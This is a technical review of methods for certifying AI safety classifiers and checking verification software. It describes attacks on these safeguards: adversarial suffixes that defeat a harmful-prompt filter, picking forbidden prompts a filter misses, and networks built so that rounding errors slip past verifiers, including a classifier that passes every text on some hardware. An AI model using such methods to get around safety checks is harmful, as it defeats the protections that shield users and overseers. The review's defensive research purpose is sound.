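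*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) proves that finding the exact worst case for one attention head, a single component of a transformer layer, is NP-hard even with two tokens when each can vary within a box. Better engineering alone will therefore probably not produce a method that always finds it quickly. The paper also gives a certificate with a known limit on its error, which helps to distinguish a weak proof from a fragile network. The certificate was tighter than standard methods on every head of the smallest GPT-2 model, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. These results cover one head at a time, but a safety classifier's verdict depends on many heads and layers together.

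### A box around known harm

Kezins and colleagues avoid the loose bounds by leaving the transformer out of the proof. They run known harmful texts through the classifier and record the list of numbers x that the last hidden layer produces for each one. They draw a box around these points and check whether the final layer scores every point in the box above the threshold τ.

The score is σ(w·x + b), and the sigmoid function σ always rises with its input, so the lowest score in the box comes from the smallest weighted sum. Each coordinate contributes to that sum separately. If coordinate i ranges from lᵢ to uᵢ, the minimum is

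z_min = Σᵢ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b

and the box is certified if σ(z_min) > τ.

Suppose the weights are (2, −1), b is 0, and the box runs from 1 to 3 on the first coordinate and from 0 to 1 on the second. The first coordinate contributes least at its low end, where it adds 2 × 1 = 2. The second has a negative weight, so it contributes least at its high end, where it adds −1 × 1 = −1. The minimum weighted sum is 2 − 1 = 1, at the corner (1, 1), and the score there is σ(1) ≈ 0.73. The box is certified at a threshold of 0.7 but not at 0.8.

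This calculation is exact and takes very little time, even for a large model. Kezins and colleagues also rotate the coordinates to fit the box more closely around the points. They rotate the weights in the same way, so no score changes.

The result doesn't show how much of a failing box causes the failure. In the example, 98% of the box scores above 0.8, and only a small area near one corner scores below that.

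### Three toxicity classifiers

The researchers trained their own classifiers from BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B on AEGIS 2.0, a general safety dataset. They built the final boxes from 10,000 harmful items in ToxiGen, a machine-generated collection of hateful and harmless text about social groups. To check how well a box captured harm, they also built boxes from 9,900 of these items and tested them on the remaining 100 and on 100 harmless items.

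The verification used two thresholds for each classifier. The optimal threshold gives the best balance between misses and false alarms on a test set of 200 ToxiGen items. The pessimistic threshold is low enough to catch all 100 harmful items in that set. For Llama-3.1-8B, the two thresholds are the same.

| | BERT | GPT-2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal threshold | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.80 |
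| Accuracy | 90% | 80% | 98.5% |
| Harmful test items caught | 86% | 85% | 100% |
| Pessimistic threshold | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Harmless test items blocked at that threshold | 59% | 83% | 3% |
| Lowest score among the 10,000 harmful items | 0.070 | 0.002 | 0.003 |

Kezins and colleagues checked a single box around all the harmful points, then smaller boxes around clusters of them. Every classifier failed on every configuration at both thresholds. They conclude that none of the classifiers offers a strict guarantee over the region of harmful behaviour.

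### Why the boxes failed

The last row of the table shows why the single boxes failed. Each box contains all 10,000 harmful items, and at least one of those items scores below both thresholds, so the box must fail. Kezins and colleagues cite these low scores as evidence that the holes are real and don't come from oversized boxes. They are right that the classifiers miss real items, but they found those misses by running the classifiers, which doesn't require formal verification.

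The misses are also to be expected. If the 100 harmful test items are a random sample, a threshold just low enough to catch them all will miss about 1% of similar items on average.

The smaller boxes are harder to interpret. The clustering method can exclude outliers from every cluster, and the paper doesn't report whether the lowest-scoring items were in a box. It also gives one result per configuration, so one bad box among several would be enough for a failure.

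A box can fail even if the classifier blocks every text used to draw it. In the worked example, suppose the only two harmful texts produce the points (1, 0) and (3, 1), which score 0.88 and 0.99, both above 0.8. The smallest box around them is the one in the example, and it fails at 0.8 because the corner (1, 1) scores too low, even though no text produces that point.

On the straight line between the two points, the weighted sum stays between 2 and 5, so every point on the line scores above 0.8. Likewise, for any number of points, the lowest score in their convex hull (the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them) occurs at one of the original points. Verifying the hull is therefore equivalent to testing the original texts. A box certificate adds information only about the extra space in the box, so its added value depends on which other texts land there.

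As with word embeddings, most points in that space come from no text. Kezins and colleagues say it is "fundamentally impossible" to turn a counterexample point back into a text, but that is too strong for points that do come from one. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in models of the same type as GPT-2 and Llama, different prompts almost certainly produce different final states, so the prompt can in principle be recovered from the final state alone. The paper's practical algorithm needs the state at every position in the text, as does the method in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026). Neither method can recover a text for a point that no text produces, but an attacker who can send only text can't reach such a point.

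GPT-2's box captured 83% of the held-out harmful items, but only 56% of the items inside it were harmful. Some of the "safety hole" may therefore be places where the classifier correctly allows harmless text. Retraining the classifier until this box was certified would teach it to block those harmless texts too.

### Harm defined by samples

The experiment had no written policy, so the boxes stand in for one, and harm meant whatever resembled the 10,000 ToxiGen items. Kezins and colleagues acknowledge that a category missing from the samples, such as self-harm or weapons, gets no box and therefore no certificate. A box drawn from samples also inherits any mistakes in their labels. In one of the two missed items printed in the paper, the user lists insults about women and the model replies with a remark about news articles from Philadelphia. Whether that exchange is a violation depends on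 whether the policy covers the prompt or only the reply.

Boxes built from a good collection of harmful samples may still miss most new ones. Llama-3.1-8B was the most accurate classifier, but its harmful items were the hardest to enclose. The box built from 9,900 of them contained only 23% of the other 100, and using several smaller boxes raised this to at most 28%. If the boxes had been certified, the proof would have applied to fewer than a third of new toxic items from the same source.

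Kezins and colleagues suggest that the larger model spreads harm over a wide region. They also mention the number of dimensions, which could account for much of the result. Llama-3.1-8B's last hidden layer has 4,096 coordinates, and a new item falls outside the box if it is out of range on any of them. The chance that a new item falls outside the range of 9,900 similar items on one coordinate is about 1 in 5,000. If the coordinates were independent, the item would stay within range on all 4,096 only 44% of the time. With 768 coordinates, as in the smallest GPT-2, it would do so 86% of the time, close to the 83% that Kezins and colleagues measured for their GPT-2 classifier.

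Another problem with drawing the box inside the classifier is that the box then depends on how the classifier represents texts. Suppose a classifier has learned nothing about Bangla and gives every Bangla text nearly the same representation, with a low score. A developer whose samples are all in English could draw a box and obtain a certificate for a classifier that lets through every violation in Bangla. The proof about the final layer would be correct, but it would not cover the transformer, where the fault lies. For Llama-3.1-8B, the verified part has about 4,100 parameters, while the whole model has about 8 billion.

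### Fitting a distribution instead

Kezins and colleagues also describe the harmful points with a Gaussian mixture model, which fits one or more bell-shaped clouds to them. In a single cloud, the weighted sum w·x + b follows a normal distribution with some mean μ and standard deviation s. The share of the cloud that the classifier blocks is

1 − Φ((ln(τ/(1 − τ)) − μ) / s)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. With μ = 2, s = 1 and τ = 0.8, it is 73%. If there are several clouds, the method averages their results, weighted by size.

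At the optimal threshold, this gives a coverage of 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama-3.1-8B and 55% for BERT. At the pessimistic threshold, coverage rises to 98% for GPT-2 and 100% for BERT but stays at 80% for Llama-3.1-8B. The paper concludes that BERT's safety is unusually sensitive to the threshold. But at the pessimistic threshold, BERT also blocks 59% of harmless test items and GPT-2 blocks 83%. BERT's coverage of the samples can't be exactly 100%, because one of the 10,000 scored 0.070, below the threshold of 0.13.

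The researchers call these figures probabilistic certificates, but they are exact only for the fitted clouds. For real texts they are estimates, and they differ from the direct measurements. At the optimal threshold, BERT caught 86% of the harmful test items, compared with an estimated coverage of 55%, and Llama-3.1-8B caught all of them, compared with an estimated 80%. These gaps are too large to be chance in a random sample of 100. Either the clouds fit the scores badly or the test items aren't typical. The researchers could find out which by counting how many of the 10,000 items score above the threshold, but the paper reports only the lowest scores. That count would also be a better estimate of coverage, because it requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution.

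### What would count as progress

Researchers would learn more by certifying a region around samples that the classifier already blocks. They would then have to show that the region contains unseen violations, preferably in styles or languages missing from the samples, and few harmless texts. Casadio and colleagues propose measuring both and reporting them with the share of regions verified. If a region failed verification, a counterexample would be much more useful as a text that people could read and judge.

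Verification could also start from the text itself. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) argues that it is feasible only when the set of inputs has a structured description, such as a regular language. For example, a developer could write a template for requests to make a nerve agent, with gaps for different wordings. If there are five gaps and 20 choices for each, the template produces 3.2 million texts, and the developer can run the classifier on all of them. With ten gaps it produces about 10 trillion, which would take over 300 years to test at a thousand texts a second. A proof would cover them all, and every counterexample would be a readable request.

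Such a proof would have to follow the texts through the whole transformer. In the survey by Casadio and colleagues, the largest transformers verified without relying on random sampling had around a million parameters. Only one earlier study used a safety-critical dataset, a collection of toxic comments, and its networks were small recurrent ones. Memory is also a limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that the weights of one very wide layer can take up 4 gigabytes before the verifier stores any intermediate results. Their methods for splitting the work between two processors cut peak memory by a third to a half but don't tighten the bounds.

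Existing certificates for larger text classifiers mostly cover altered versions of a given input, such as a sentence with some words replaced by synonyms. A template proof would cover more varied texts, but someone would still have to check that the policy forbids everything the template can produce. If a gap in the template could be filled with "detect" as well as "make", the classifier would have to block questions about how to detect a nerve agent for the proof to succeed.

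## What do robustness certificates guarantee about the policy?

A robustness certificate is a proof that a verdict stays the same when the input changes in stated ways. For example, it might show that adding a few words to a blocked request can't get it through. The certificates in this section cover texts and records that a system could receive, unlike the boxes that Kezins and colleagues drew inside a classifier.

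Each proof takes some verdict or score as its reference. In most published methods, the reference comes from another trained model that the user supplies. The certificate then establishes fidelity to that model. Fidelity to the policy also depends on how often the model is right, which the proof doesn't address.

### Erasing what the attacker added

By 2023, automated attacks could find strings of tokens that made a language model answer a harmful request when added to the end of it. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, proposed a defence called erase-and-check. It uses a base filter, which is any classifier that flags harmful prompts, and a limit d on how many tokens the attacker can add:

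1. Run the base filter on the whole prompt.
2. Remove the last token and run the filter again. Repeat until d tokens are gone.
3. Block the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions.

Suppose d is 20 and an attacker adds 15 tokens to a harmful prompt P. One of the versions that erase-and-check tests has those 15 tokens removed, so it is P. If the filter flags P, erase-and-check blocks the altered prompt, whatever the 15 tokens are. So for any set of harmful prompts, erase-and-check blocks at least as large a share after such additions as the base filter flags without them.

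Kumar and colleagues report that the method, with Llama 2 as the filter, certifiably detects 92% of harmful prompts even with 20 tokens added. They got this figure by running Llama 2 on 520 unaltered prompts from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests. It is therefore the base filter's detection rate, and would be the same for 5 added tokens or 500. A filter that flagged every prompt would have a certified detection rate of 100%.

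A higher token limit makes a harmless prompt more likely to be flagged, because the filter checks more shortened versions of the prompt. If someone asks "How do I build a bomb shelter?", the filter also checks "How do I build a bomb". With a limit of 20, the Llama 2 version passed 97% of harmless prompts in tests, but no certificate guarantees this rate. The researchers also trained a smaller filter, DistilBERT, partly on shortened harmless prompts labelled as safe. This reduces overblocking, but it could teach a filter to pass "How do I build a bomb", which would also lower the certified detection rate.

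DistilBERT flagged all 120 harmful test prompts, so its certified rate is 100%. Even if those prompts were a random sample of harmful requests, the zero-miss formula would allow a miss rate of up to about 2.5%. The test prompts also came from the same collection as the harmful training prompts.

The certificate is still useful, because without the erasing, an automated attack needed only 12 added tokens to reduce DistilBERT's detection rate to zero. But the guarantee applies only if the altered prompt contains the original one intact. An attacker who rewords the request creates a new prompt, which the filter may not flag.

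Covering additions in other places takes more computation. If the attacker can insert one block of text anywhere, the number of versions to check grows roughly with the prompt's length times d. If the attacker can scatter single tokens through the prompt, the filter has to check every combination of deletions, which is about 770,000 versions for a 30-token prompt and a limit of six. In the researchers' tests with that limit, DistilBERT took an average of 28 seconds per prompt.

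### A filter that misses one prompt in ten

Suppose a policy forbids 1,000 particular prompts, and a filter blocks 900 of them. A certificate shows that adding up to 20 tokens to any of those 900 prompts never changes the filter's verdict. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, each prompt has more than 10⁸⁹ possible additions of exactly 20 tokens, so the certificate covers far more texts than anyone could test. It does not cover the other 100 forbidden prompts, which the filter allows even when nothing is added.

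The proof is correct. It guarantees that adding tokens to one of the 900 forbidden prompts the classifier catches won't get that prompt through, but an attacker can start from one of the 100 the classifier misses. Someone who tries forbidden prompts at random has a better than even chance of getting one through within seven attempts.

Some certificates apply to every verdict, including wrong ones. If the proof showed that no permitted addition changes any of the filter's 1,000 verdicts, it would guarantee that the 100 missed prompts keep getting through. Erase-and-check gives no such guarantee, because an addition can cause it to block a prompt it would otherwise pass.

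The certificate does make the filter's measured miss rate more useful. For any set of forbidden prompts,

miss rate after permitted additions ≤ base filter's miss rate before them

Here 10% remains an upper limit whichever tokens the attacker chooses, although a rate measured on plain prompts is normally a poor guide to prompts that an attacker has altered. The 10% still has to come from a test, so any mistakes in the labels affect it.

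### Keeping a chatbot on its subject

A company that runs a medical chatbot may want it to discuss only medicine. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) presents a method, VALID, that bounds the probability that such a system gives a particular off-topic answer, whatever the user writes. VALID uses a capable language model L and a much smaller "guide" model G that is trained only on text from the permitted subject.

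L proposes an answer y to the user's prompt x. The system compares L(y|x), the probability that L gives this answer to this prompt, with G(y), the probability that G assigns to the answer without seeing the prompt. It releases the answer only if

log₂(L(y|x) / G(y)) ≤ kN

where N is the answer's length in tokens and k is a threshold that the developer sets. If the answer fails, L proposes another, up to T times, and then the system declines to answer. For the combined system M, this gives

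M(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) × T × G(y)

for every prompt x. The proof is short. The system can release y only when L(y|x) is at most 2^(kN) × G(y), so each attempt produces y with at most that probability, and there are at most T attempts. The right-hand side doesn't contain x, so no choice of prompt can raise the bound.

Suppose an answer has ten tokens, with k = 2 and T = 1. If the answer is off-topic and G gives each token a probability of 0.01, the bound is 2²⁰ × 10⁻²⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁴. If an attacker found a prompt that made L certain to give this answer, the ratio of L's probability to G's would be far above the permitted limit, and the system would reject the answer. For an on-topic answer with a probability of 0.05 per token under G, the bound is about 10⁻⁷, roughly ten million times higher.

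For medical questions, Emde and colleagues used Llama-3-8B with a guide about a fortieth of its size. They also tested the method on Shakespeare's plays and computer science news. At thresholds that wrongly rejected 10% of on-topic answers, 95% of the off-topic test answers had a bound below 10⁻¹⁰. Tighter bounds reduced accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions. The unrestricted model scored 73.4%, compared with 66.7% when every off-topic answer in the test set had to have a bound of 10⁻⁵, and 47.7% at 10⁻¹⁰.

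Each of these bounds applies to a single answer. Adding up the bounds for every possible off-topic answer would limit the chance of going off-topic at all, but there are too many to list, so the researchers use a finite collection. They suggest that a service receiving ten requests a second could aim for a bound of about 10⁻⁹ if it can tolerate one off-topic answer from the collection a year. That bound is low enough for a single answer, which could appear about 0.3 times in a year's 315 million requests, but a collection of 1,000 answers that all reached the bound could produce about 300 off-topic replies a year.

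### When the guide is wrong

The certificate compares the system with G, so it inherits G's mistakes. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax chatbot. "Once a year" is a good answer to how often a tax report is due, and G would presumably give it a high probability. The same answer is bad advice for someone who asks how often to shower, but G evaluates the answer without the question. Emde and colleagues also expect that G often fails to distinguish a sentence from a similar one with the opposite meaning.

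Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLM Domain Certification with Pretrained Guide Models*, tested this weakness. They reversed the correct answers to PubMedQA questions and had a language model write convincing but false explanations. The text was still medical, but a medical service would want to block it. The probability that VALID scored a true answer above a false one was 0.74 or 0.80, depending on how much data its guide model was trained on. Guessing would give 0.5, and an ordinary small language model with no special training reached 0.84.

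The paper's own method, PRISM, starts from a pretrained guide and trains it on both permitted and off-topic answers. In the most accurate version, the guide is a classifier and its score replaces G(y). This version reached 0.92 on the false medical answers. It scored 72.4% on PubMedQA with a bound of 10⁻⁵, almost the same as the unrestricted model's 72.5%.

In the same comparison, VALID scored 31.8%, less than half of what Emde and colleagues had reported at that bound. Zhang and colleagues drew most of their off-topic answers from other collections, which may explain the difference. On real conversations from a public dataset, VALID could give a bound below 1 only by rejecting more than half of the valid medical answers. A certified bound therefore depends heavily on which answers are used to represent the forbidden ones.

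PRISM's improvement comes from using a better reference with the same inequality as before. But if the guide is a classifier, anyone relying on the certificate has to ask whether that classifier matches the policy.

### When the data may be wrong

An AI agent that approves payments relies on data from other programs, and those data may be stale or mislabeled. *CAGE* (Delattre, Wang and Cao, 2026) certifies the decision to allow an action across a range of possible errors that combine one mistake in a category, such as the source of a record, with a small change in the numbers.

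In their example, an agent tries to approve a transaction with a risk score of 0.46. The record lists a credit check as its source, and the policy allows scores up to 0.60 for credit checks. If the record really came from a sanctions screen, the limit is 0.52. The score may also be off by 0.10 in either direction. With either error alone, the score stays within the limit, since 0.56 is below 0.60 and 0.46 is below 0.52. Together, they put the score at 0.56, above the limit of 0.52, so CAGE refuses and sends the case to a person.

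CAGE checks the numbers differently depending on the form of the policy. If the policy consists of limits like these, CAGE-Exact tests the worst score for every possible source. Delattre and colleagues call the result "policy-certified". They applied CAGE-Exact to a third party's coded version of the income ceilings for French social housing, which vary by zone. In 1,773 cases, each error alone was harmless but the combination broke the rule. A program that checked only the recorded values granted all of these cases, while CAGE-Exact granted none.

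If there is no executable policy, developers train a network, or "gate", on labelled examples. CAGE-Lip uses a network whose score can't change by more than its numerical input does. If the score is above 0.10 for every possible source, an input error of up to 0.10 can't bring it to zero, so the gate would still allow the action. CAGE-Lip calls this "gate-certified".

A robustness certificate can be valid even when the gate's decision violates the policy. Suppose the source is certain and the policy's limit is 0.60, but the gate has learned a limit of 0.65. If the recorded score is 0.54, the true score could be as high as 0.64. The gate would still approve at 0.64, so the certificate is valid, but the policy forbids approval at that score.

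In one test on 10,000 records based on real transactions, 8.2% of CAGE-Lip's certified approvals were unsafe somewhere in the permitted range, according to the policy that had supplied the labels. The proof about the gate was still correct every time. CAGE-Lip made no such errors in several other tests, so the mismatch with the policy came from that particular gate.

A more powerful verifier doesn't help with this. In another experiment, CAGE-Lip certified about a third of the cases that were safe throughout the range and made no false approvals. An exact verifier applied to the same gate certified all of the safe cases, but it also certified some that the policy forbade, at a rate of 0.85% in one of three domains. These were errors in the gate itself, which CAGE-Lip had been too conservative to certify.

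The researchers also tested a gate on a policy threshold it hadn't seen in training. Under attack, the uncertified gate made false approvals 47.5% of the time, and the certified version made none. No theorem about the gate guarantees this result, because the gate hadn't learned the new threshold. A likely reason is that the certified gate's caution left spare margin. CAGE-RS, another version, adds random noise to the input and requires the gate to approve nearly every time. In the researchers' setting, an ideal gate of this kind approves only cases at least 0.228 inside its boundary. With a learned limit of 0.60, it approves recorded scores up to about 0.37, for which the true score is at most 0.47. These approvals would all still be safe if the policy's limit fell to 0.50, but some would be unsafe if it fell to 0.45, and the certificate would be the same in both cases.

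The hardest test used actual fraud as the standard. No set of limits defines fraud, so the gate had to learn it from labels, and did so only moderately well. CAGE-Lip certified 72% of the legitimate transactions. When an attacker could alter the data within the permitted range, it also approved 41% of the fraudulent ones, compared with 47% to 49% for an uncertified gate. CAGE-RS approved 4.4% of the fraudulent transactions but certified only 40% of the legitimate ones.

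Real data can also fall outside the range that the proof covers. The numbers in records from the same payment card drifted by more than the permitted amount after about ten seconds. As the researchers allowed older records, the whole system's false approvals rose from 1.8% to 7.1%, but approvals within the range remained safe.

### Proving how often a model passes a check

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) certifies a language model instead of a classifier. For a given prompt, it computes a lower and an upper bound on the probability that the model's answer passes an automatic check. It builds the model's possible answers token by token, always extending the most probable unfinished one, and runs the check on each complete answer. The lower bound is the total probability of the answers that have passed. The upper bound is 1 minus the total probability of those that have failed.

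In the paper's small example, a user asks for a command to list files, and an answer fails the check if it contains rm, chmod or /etc/passwd. After running the model eight times, BEAVER has found passing answers with a total probability of 0.58 and one failing answer with a probability of 0.09. It hasn't resolved the answers that make up the remaining 0.33, so the model passes with a probability between 0.58 and 0.91.

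BEAVER can work faster when later text can't undo a violation. An answer that begins with rm will fail however it continues, so BEAVER can count it as a failure immediately. In the example, this saves three runs and lowers the upper bound to 0.83. BEAVER also works with other kinds of rules, as long as the check always gives the same verdict on the same complete answer.

The bounds are correct for the check, but the check may not match what the user wants to prevent. The command "find . -delete" erases files but contains none of the three banned strings, so it would count towards the lower bound. In the privacy experiment, the check looked for 3,294 email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of company emails, so an address outside that list would pass.

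Wadhwa and colleagues checked for toxic language with Detoxify, a trained classifier. They called a prompt risky if they could prove that the model fails the check more than 10% of the time. Gemma-3-12B was risky on 281 of 300 prompts with adversarial instructions, and Qwen3-4B on 54. With the same budget, a method based on random sampling could prove this for only 52 of Gemma's prompts. These are strong results about how often the models' answers fail Detoxify. BEAVER counts any insult that Detoxify misses as a pass, and any harmless remark that it flags as a failure. The researchers state that their guarantees are relative to the check.

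The proofs also cover only the prompts tested, answers of up to 16 or 32 tokens and one setting for the model's randomness. BEAVER requires access to the model's probabilities for each next token, so outsiders can't apply it to most commercial models.

### Comparing the references

The methods differ in what they hold fixed, what they allow to change and where their reference comes from:

| Method | What is fixed | What may vary | Reference | Who supplies it |
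|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erase-and-check | The original harmful prompt | Tokens added to it, up to a limit | The base filter's verdict on the original | The developer, who chooses or trains the filter |
| VALID and PRISM | The answer | The user's prompt, without limit | The guide's score for the answer | The developer, who trains the guide |
| CAGE-Exact | The proposed action and the recorded data | The true source and numbers, within a range | Executable rules | Whoever writes the policy in code |
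| CAGE-Lip and CAGE-RS | The proposed action and the recorded data | The true source and numbers, within a range | A trained gate | The developer, who trains it on labels |
| BEAVER | The model and the prompt | The model's answer | An automatic check | Whoever wrote or trained the check |

Covering a wider range of variation doesn't make up for a poor reference. VALID allows any prompt, a much larger set than erase-and-check covers, but its guide isn't given the prompt. CAGE-Exact allows only small errors in structured data, but it is the only one of these methods designed to use the policy's own rules as its reference. Those rules must still match what their authors meant, which depends on how the policy is translated into code.

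When the reference is a trained model, its errors need to be measured separately, using labels assigned according to the policy, not by the model. Delattre and colleagues recommend continued audits of learned gates for this reason. An audit should sample the cases that the certificate approves, because a wrong approval comes with a valid proof, and people may be less inclined to question it.

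## Who checks the verification software?

A proof about a classifier is only as reliable as the software that produced it. A verifier can be wrong because its mathematics is wrong, because its code implements the mathematics incorrectly, or because it assumes exact arithmetic while the classifier computes with rounded numbers. Researchers have documented failures of the last two kinds in some of the best-known verifiers. Most of the examples involve small image classifiers, but anyone verifying a safety classifier would probably start with the same tools.

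### Planted counterexamples

Anyone can check a verifier's counterexample by running the network on it, but when a verifier reports that none exists, there is usually nothing to run. This is a problem for VNN-COMP, a yearly competition between verifiers, because the organizers often don't know the right answers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the scoring. A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and giving up scores zero. A team that cared only about its score would therefore let its tool answer whenever the chance of error was below 1 in 16. If two tools disagree, the organizers run the network on the reported counterexample. But if no tool finds a counterexample, a false claim that none exists earns the full 10 points.

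In a 2023 competition, a verifier called Marabou reported that it had proved every property in a set of image transformers. No other entrant could find a counterexample to any of them, and the error nearly went unnoticed. The organizers later found that the results were unsound because of problems with an external solver.

*SoundnessBench* avoids this problem by planting the counterexamples. The researchers trained each network to misclassify chosen points while resisting attacks everywhere else. They kept only the planted points that strong attacks, including one restarted 1,000 times, failed to find. Many verifiers run a quick attack before they attempt a proof, so the attack would find an easy counterexample and the proof method would go untested.

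Three of the four tested verifiers certified networks that had planted counterexamples. The 2023 version of Marabou did so in 29 of 30 cases across three networks, and its developers suspect a fault in how it works with a commercial solver. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both failed on networks with average pooling, a step that replaces each small block of numbers with its average. In one mode, each tool certified all 10 planted cases on two such networks. Both used the auto_LiRPA library, which handled average pooling correctly only when each block started where the previous one ended. Otherwise, it computed wrong bounds without warning. Comparing the two verifiers wouldn't have revealed the error, because they gave the same results. The library's developers have since fixed it, and α,β-CROWN later won the 2026 competition.

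A verifier that certifies nothing would pass this test, just as a classifier that blocks everything is sound. The networks are also tiny, with inputs of 10 to 75 numbers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) includes a version of the benchmark in which every case has a counterexample, so it is easier to pass by never reporting success. The original mixes in ordinary cases so that developers can't assume the answer.

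Another way to find bugs is to run the network on sample inputs and check that every value stays inside the bounds the verifier computed. ACT, one of the tools in the 2026 competition, does this. A value outside its bounds proves that something is wrong, but finding none is only weak evidence that the verifier is correct.

### Exact numbers and rounded ones

Computers usually do this kind of arithmetic in floating point, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes to 1 if the computer subtracts first but 0 if it adds first, because 2²⁴ + 1 needs one more binary digit than the format can hold.

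Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used such errors to contradict a verifier called MIPVerify. It is "complete", meaning that it is supposed either to prove a property or to find a counterexample. They took images for which it had certified that no small change could alter the network's label, and then:

1. They darkened each image until MIPVerify could only just certify it.
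2. They used MIPVerify to find the permitted change that came closest to altering the label.
3. They made tiny random adjustments to the resulting image until rounding errors tipped the network into a different label.

Jia and Rinard tried this on 64 images with five standard ways of computing the network, and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. They succeeded on 32 images with a fast method that has larger rounding errors, but on only 8 with the most resistant method. Ordinary images would fail far less often, since Jia and Rinard deliberately pushed theirs to the edge, as an attacker would.

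The attack failed against CROWN, a more cautious verifier, which certified none of the darkened images. Jia and Rinard then built a network specifically for CROWN, with a neuron that, in exact arithmetic, can come right up to the point of switching on but never does. CROWN certified the network, but rounding errors switched the neuron on and changed the label under all five methods of computation. This matters most when verifying a classifier supplied by an outsider.

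One response is to improve the verifier's own arithmetic. In 2021, Zombori and colleagues fooled a complete verifier through numerical weaknesses in its solver, which verifiers that propagate bounds carefully don't have. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) show that this isn't enough. They call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds hold for the network computed in exact arithmetic, and practically sound if they hold for the network as it runs on a particular system. They built networks that behave differently depending on the precision or order of the arithmetic, and none of the verifiers they tested detected the difference.

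A simplified example shows how such a network could work. Suppose a supplier builds a classifier with the score

h − 100(1 − g), where g = 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴

and h is an ordinary harm score between 0 and 1. In exact arithmetic g is 1, so the score is just h, and a verifier can prove anything that is true of h. On a system that uses single precision and adds from left to right, g is 0. The score is then h − 100, and the classifier passes every text. A verifier that computed ranges in single precision and in the same order would find only that g lies between 0 and 2, and would refuse to certify. If it subtracted first, it would get exactly 1 and miss the problem. Knowing the order isn't always possible, since systems that do many calculations in parallel may add the same numbers in a different order each time.

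According to Jia and Rinard, whoever designs a network can magnify its rounding errors until they exceed any safety margin, such as proving a property for changes of up to 0.1 and claiming it only for changes of up to 0.09999. A verifier could instead allow for the worst rounding in one implementation, but the proof might then fail when the developer moves the classifier to another chip. Another option is to restrict the network's numbers to multiples of fixed step sizes, so that the small errors can be rounded away and the verifier and the network compute the same thing. Researchers know less about training and verifying such networks.

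The competition's organizers face the same difficulty when they check counterexamples. Earlier editions accepted inputs slightly outside the permitted range, so in principle two contradictory answers could both count as correct. In 2026 the input had to satisfy the specification exactly, and the organizers ran the networks on a fixed version of the software. If the output missed the required value by no more than 0.0001, the tool still got its points, but the result couldn't be used to penalize a tool that had reported the opposite. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that in the most borderline cases, no verdict holds for every implementation.

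### Proving the rules for every network

Errors in a verifier's mathematics are the easiest to rule out by proof. Verifiers that compute ranges layer by layer need a rule for each operation. A rule is sound if inputs within their bounds always produce an output within the bounds the rule gives.

ReLU is a common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. When its input x lies between −1 and 3, a standard rule bounds the output from above by 3x/4 + 3/4. This line equals the true output at both ends, where the values are 0 and 3, and lies above it in between. If someone leaves out the constant term, the bound becomes 3x/4. At x = 3 that is 2.25, below the true output of 3, so the verifier could certify a false property.

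ProveSound, a tool by Singh and colleagues, checks for mistakes like this automatically. A developer writes the rules in a small language called ConstraintFlow. ProveSound then uses a solver to check whether any values could satisfy the old bounds but violate the new ones.

A rule has to work in every network, so Singh and colleagues construct a "symbolic" network in which the weights, values and bounds are all unknowns. It contains only the neuron whose bounds are being updated, the neurons that feed into it and any others that the rule uses. ProveSound assumes only that these neurons' existing bounds are correct. If the solver can't find a counterexample to the rule in this network, the rule holds wherever it is used in a real one. And if every step keeps the bounds correct, the final bounds are correct too, however many layers the network has.

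The theorem does limit the width of a layer. In the main tests, a neuron could have up to 2,048 inputs, or 10 for pooling operations. Within these limits, ProveSound verified the rules of simple interval bounds, DeepPoly, CROWN, DeepZ, RefineZono, Vegas and Hybrid Zonotope. Checking a simple operation usually took a few seconds or less, while checking DeepPoly's rule for weighted sums took about 15 minutes. ProveSound also detected errors that the researchers had inserted at random. Such checks are useful because developers often alter a verifier's rules to make it faster, and the original hand-written proof doesn't cover the alterations.

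The tests leave out sigmoid and tanh, for which the solver's task may be undecidable. Singh and colleagues say that rules for simple operations can be combined to cover attention layers, but they don't report on the exponential function, which ordinary softmax attention needs. So the results don't yet cover everything in a typical transformer classifier.

The proof also covers only the rules as written in ConstraintFlow, not the large libraries that people run. ProveSound verified the CROWN rule for average pooling in less than half a second, but a proof of the rule wouldn't have found the bug in auto_LiRPA, because that bug was in how the code chose the numbers for each average. The proof doesn't cover rounding either, because the solver works with exact numbers.

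### Answers that come with evidence

Proving a large program correct is difficult, but it may be enough to check each answer. In 1989, Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan proposed checkers that test a program's answer on a given input and may run the program again on related inputs. Ross McConnell, Kurt Mehlhorn and colleagues later developed the theory of certifying algorithms, which produce evidence for every answer. A much simpler program can then check the evidence.

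Suppose a school wants to split five pupils into two classes and must separate four pairs who fight: Ana and Ben, Ben and Cem, Cem and Dee, and Dee and Eli. If we draw each pupil as a point and each pair as a line, the question is whether the graph is bipartite, meaning that its points can be coloured with two colours so that every line joins points of different colours. A certifying program outputs "yes" and a colouring, with Ana, Cem and Eli in red and Ben and Dee in blue. The checker confirms that each of the four pairs has one pupil of each colour.

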